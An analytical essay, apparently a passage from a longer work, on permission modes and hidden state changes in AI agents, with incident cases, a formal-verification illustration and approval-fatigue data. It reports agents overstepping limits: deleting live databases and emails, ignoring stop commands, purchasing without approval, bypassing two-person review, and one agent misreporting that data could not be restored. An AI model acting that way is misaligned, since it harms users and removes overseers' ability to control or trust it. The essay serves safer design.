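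| Setting | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading files, and usually commands that pass an automatic check |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic safety checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy a project folder. In Manual mode, it asks before deleting a file. In Accept edits mode, it can delete files in that folder without asking, and in Plan mode it only proposes the deletions. A status bar shows the active mode, and pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next one.

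Claude Code's permission setting at the start of a session depends on how the user launched the program, several settings files and a built-in default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in Auto. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, but a user who missed it could still expect requests for approval that no longer come.

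Auto also changes the effect of rules that users have written. For example, a rule may let the agent run any Python program without asking. Claude Code suspends such broad rules in Auto so that the automatic check can review the commands, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

### Memory and the choice of model

An agent's memory can also act as a mode. If a user in Auto writes "don't push" (send code to a shared repository), the automatic check blocks any push. But the check finds this limit by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns that when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it may remove the message that set the limit. The agent could then push the code even though the user had changed nothing. This would be an indirect mode change, and also a hidden mode if nothing on the screen showed that the limit was gone. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee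 to write a "deny" rule, which the software enforces in every setting.

Some products also change the underlying model automatically. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that sent individual ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model. The news site The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users, and that one user's technical review found that harmless personal messages triggered the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A user therefore had to suspect a change before checking for one. The answer might also have been misleading, because the system chose a model for each message and the one that answered the question might not have written the previous reply.

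According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also automatically moves subscribers on the $200 plan to an older model at a medium thinking level when they reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

Conversations with Anthropic's Claude Fable models switch to a less capable Opus model when a safety check flags a request, for example about offensive hacking or some kinds of biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user did not write can trigger a switch. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

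When Anthropic released Fable 5, it made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models and did not tell users. After many complaints, it made the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust.

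This argument for hidden modes hardly arises in a cockpit, where the designers have no reason to keep the pilots from understanding the system. It has some merit when users are looking for gaps. But the secrecy harmed honest users, who could not tell a deliberately limited answer from the model's best effort. Anthropic itself called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

### Planning modes that did not prevent action

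Many programming agents have a planning mode, in which the agent is supposed to study the task and propose changes without making them. A user left one such agent, Cursor, in plan mode and returned to find it had begun carrying out a half-finished plan. The user's report on Cursor's forum, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, describes deleted files and almost 50 new, unwanted ones. An accidental click is unlikely because the user was away from the desk. Cursor confirmed in a reply that its team knew about plans running without approval. The report's analysis of the cause is only a guess, because Cursor's own agent wrote it.

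A reply to another report, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, explains more generally that the agent sometimes broke planning mode's limits, and that the model was more likely to lose the constraint in long conversations. This suggests that the limit was at least partly an instruction that the language model could fail to follow, rather than a block in the surrounding software. A third user, in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, wanted the agent to update a plan, but the agent carried it out instead. The user suggested limiting the agent to reading until someone pressed a button to approve the plan.

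These users knew which mode they had selected. If the designers intended plan mode to make edits impossible, the software was defective. If they intended only to tell the model not to edit, the software may have met its specification, but the specification was too weak for something called plan mode.

A complaint about OpenAI's programming agent Codex is closer to mode confusion. In *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user was surprised that the agent changed files in a mode recommended for chatting or for planning "before diving in". The user had inferred from the mode's name that it would block edits, as many people probably would, but the description the user quoted contained no such guarantee.

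### What 695 incident reports record

Forum complaints show that such surprises happen, but they are a haphazard sample. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched more systematically for failures between people and AI agents. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total, for product names, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the original reports and excluded 255, mostly cases that did not involve a deployed agent, caused no actual failure, or did not arise from an agent's interaction with people.

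That left 695 incidents. The researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of them, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups in more than 16 rounds. They ended up with 12 failure types, and one incident can belong to several. To test the definitions, two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement on the failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

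The researchers also separated incidents in which a person took part at each step from those in which the agent acted on its own between human interventions.

| Failure type | Incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
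| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |

Three of these relate most directly to modes. Limited visibility means users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do. Insufficient control means they could not easily pause, redirect or restrict it. In a boundary violation, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

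The counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not show how common each failure is. Boundary violations outnumber cases of limited visibility by almost seven to one, but an unwanted purchase is much easier to notice and report than a missing indicator. Users who never find out what an agent did cannot report it. The researchers also used a broad definition of an agent, which included companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot.

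None of the 12 types corresponds to mode confusion. Reports seldom recorded details such as approval requirements or background work consistently enough for the researchers to code them, so the collection cannot show how many users misread a setting. Individual incidents are more informative. In one, ChatGPT addressed people by first names they had never given it, including people who had turned its memory off. In another, a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. Whoever gave the agent that token may not have known how much access it granted.

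### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent later reported that it had acted "during an active code and action freeze".

Lemkin gave a clear instruction and the agent disobeyed it; he had not misread a setting. But he may have overestimated how much protection the instruction gave him. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one request that the agent weighs against others. Calling it a freeze makes it sound like a state of the system.

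Replit's response suggests the design was also at fault. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode and an automatic separation between development and live databases. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". Before that, an agent used for development could reach live data, and no instruction could reliably protect that data. Masad also said the deletion should never have been possible, so it is unclear whether Replit's specification allowed the deletion or the product failed to meet the specification.

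The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back, but he recovered the data. A mode annunciator is usually accurate, even when pilots misunderstand it. An agent's description of its own state is much less reliable because the language model generates it the same way as any other reply.

The other case is a purchase by OpenAI's Operator. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Fowler writes that Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. He told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43.

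Fowler's request was slightly ambiguous, since someone who provides a delivery address might want a delivery. But OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order, so it should have asked Fowler either way. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

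Fowler's expectation therefore matched the published description, and the product behaved differently. This is an automation surprise but a poor example of a requirements fault.

The case did include a hidden state. Operator needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery sites, and the logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. He did not think of this at the time. A warning that the agent could now spend money might have made him more careful. A stronger requirement that blocked the agent from using the cards until he approved an order would have protected him even when the confirmation failed.

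### How far a formal check can reach

In an AI agent, the language model proposes actions, and the software around it decides whether to run them, ask the user or refuse. Claude Code decides in a fixed order. In a simplified form, the order in Auto is:

1. Apply any rule of the user's that allows the action, blocks it or requires a question.
2. Allow reading, and allow edits to files in the working folder.
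3. Send everything else to a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether the action is safe.

The first two steps are ordinary program logic, although the full version has many exceptions. An analyst could write them as a state machine and search it as Joshi and colleagues searched their flight guidance specification. But nobody has written down exactly which actions the classifier will block, so the analyst has to assume that it might approve or refuse anything it receives.

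The language model's behaviour is not fully specified either, and it can vary between identical requests. A search can still be useful if the analyst lets the language model propose any action at any time, which allows more than would really happen, as Rushby's loose model of the MD-88 does. If the search finds no way for the agent to edit a file before the user approves a plan, then nothing the language model proposes can cause such an edit.

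This conclusion holds only if the state machine includes everything the software allows, which is difficult to ensure because the same deletion can be written as many different commands. Anthropic acknowledges that in one configuration, Claude can run commands in forms that the user's rules do not match. In that configuration, a proof that a rule blocks one command would be weak evidence that the agent cannot delete the file.

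A search cannot establish that the agent will do what the user meant, because a request such as "tidy up this folder" has no complete specification to check against. Degani and Heymann's method requires a deterministic machine, so the analyst could apply it only to the permission software, to determine whether users can tell from the display if the next change to a file will need their approval.

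### An illustration: approving a plan

This invented example shows how such a search works. An agent has three permission settings. In Ask, it requests approval before every change. In Plan, it makes no changes, and in Auto, it makes changes without asking.

When the user approves a plan, the software switches to Auto mode so that the agent can work without interruptions. The user thinks they have only accepted the plan's contents and that the agent will go back to Ask mode.

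The model needs three variables. `setting` is the agent's actual permission setting, `believed` is the setting the user thinks is active, and `plan_ready` is true when a plan is waiting for approval.

| Event | When it can happen | Effect on the agent | Effect on `believed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns on planning | Setting is Ask | Setting becomes Plan | Becomes Plan |
| Agent presents a plan | Setting is Plan | Plan becomes ready | None |
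| User approves the plan | A plan is ready | Setting becomes Auto and the plan is no longer waiting | Becomes Ask |
| Agent changes a file | Setting is Ask or Auto | In Ask, the user must approve first | None |

The invariant is `setting = believed`. At the start, both are Ask. Changing a file does not affect any of the variables, so turning on planning is the only event that leads to a new state. From there, only presenting a plan does, and then only approving it. The search therefore produces this error trace:

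| Event | Actual setting | Setting the user believes is active |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask | Ask |
| User turns on planning | Plan | Plan |
| Agent presents a plan | Plan | Plan |
| User approves the plan | Auto | Ask |

The invariant fails on the last line, but the user has no reason to notice yet. The surprise comes when the agent deletes a file that the plan did not mention, because the user expected the agent to ask for approval first.

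The designer could make approving a plan return the agent to Ask. The search would then find three states and no violation, but the user would have to approve every change in a plan they had already accepted. The designer could instead permit only the changes in the plan, but then something has to judge whether a particular deletion falls within a plan written in ordinary language, which a state machine cannot do.

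A third remedy is to keep Auto and say so on the button, as Claude Code does. A user who approves a plan can typically choose "Yes, and use auto mode" or "Yes, manually approve edits", so anyone who reads the options should know what will happen.

The Shift+Tab shortcut is riskier. During planning it normally leaves plan mode, but once the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan. A user who wanted to stop planning could press it just as the prompt appeared, much as the MD-88 captain turned the wheel a moment after the autopilot had changed mode. Anthropic documents this and tells users to press Esc first.

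In Claude Code, approving a single action can also restore a wider permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Approving the action in the prompt resumes Auto mode. A user who thought the agent had gone back to Manual mode could approve that action and wrongly expect the agent to keep asking for approval.

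Approving a plan may also change the model. Claude Code's "opusplan" option uses an Opus model for planning and a Sonnet model for carrying out the plan, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. The user has to select this option, so the change should surprise few people, but it resembles the effect of the A320 button at Strasbourg, which changed the lateral mode together with the vertical one.

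### What requirements could demand

The cases suggest several requirements for AI agents:

- If a product presents a limit as a mode, software outside the language model enforces it.
- Approving an action or a plan does not widen the agent's permissions unless the user separately chooses that.
- The display shows the permission setting, the model in use and the accounts the agent can reach, and draws attention to any change the user did not make.
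- A stop command works without the language model's cooperation.
- The agent cannot destroy the backups needed to undo its own actions.

A search of the permission software could test the first two, within the limits of the state machine. The third also needs tests with users, since a complete display can still be hard to read.

The requirement about stopping comes from an incident in which an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta director's emails. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and shutting the agent down. They also argue that an "undo" button is not enough, because it works only if the original action left something to restore.

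### Prompts that people stop reading

More prompts and indicators may only give users more to ignore. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier used in Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

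Anthropic published these results to justify making Auto the default, and the test may exaggerate how careless people are because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. It also fits Boeing's finding that pilots missed many mode changes that the display had highlighted.

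The objection is strong when an agent asks about every action, but weaker when it asks about only a few important ones. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected the plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading many of them. Plan approval is therefore a good time to ask users to decide on permissions, provided the choice is explicit.

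Replacing the user's approval with a classifier avoids approval fatigue but makes it harder for the user to predict what the agent will do. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may also skip an approval step or inherit the authority of the person it was supposed to ask. Amazon's Kiro agent deleted and recreated part of a cloud service without the two-person approval required for such changes, because it had an engineer's elevated access. The service was down in mainland China for about 13 hours.

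Limits that the software enforces do not depend on anyone's attention. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, whether or not the user reads the status bar. Such limits are practical only for actions the agent never needs to take, and some users want an agent to change live systems. For high-stakes changes to those systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.
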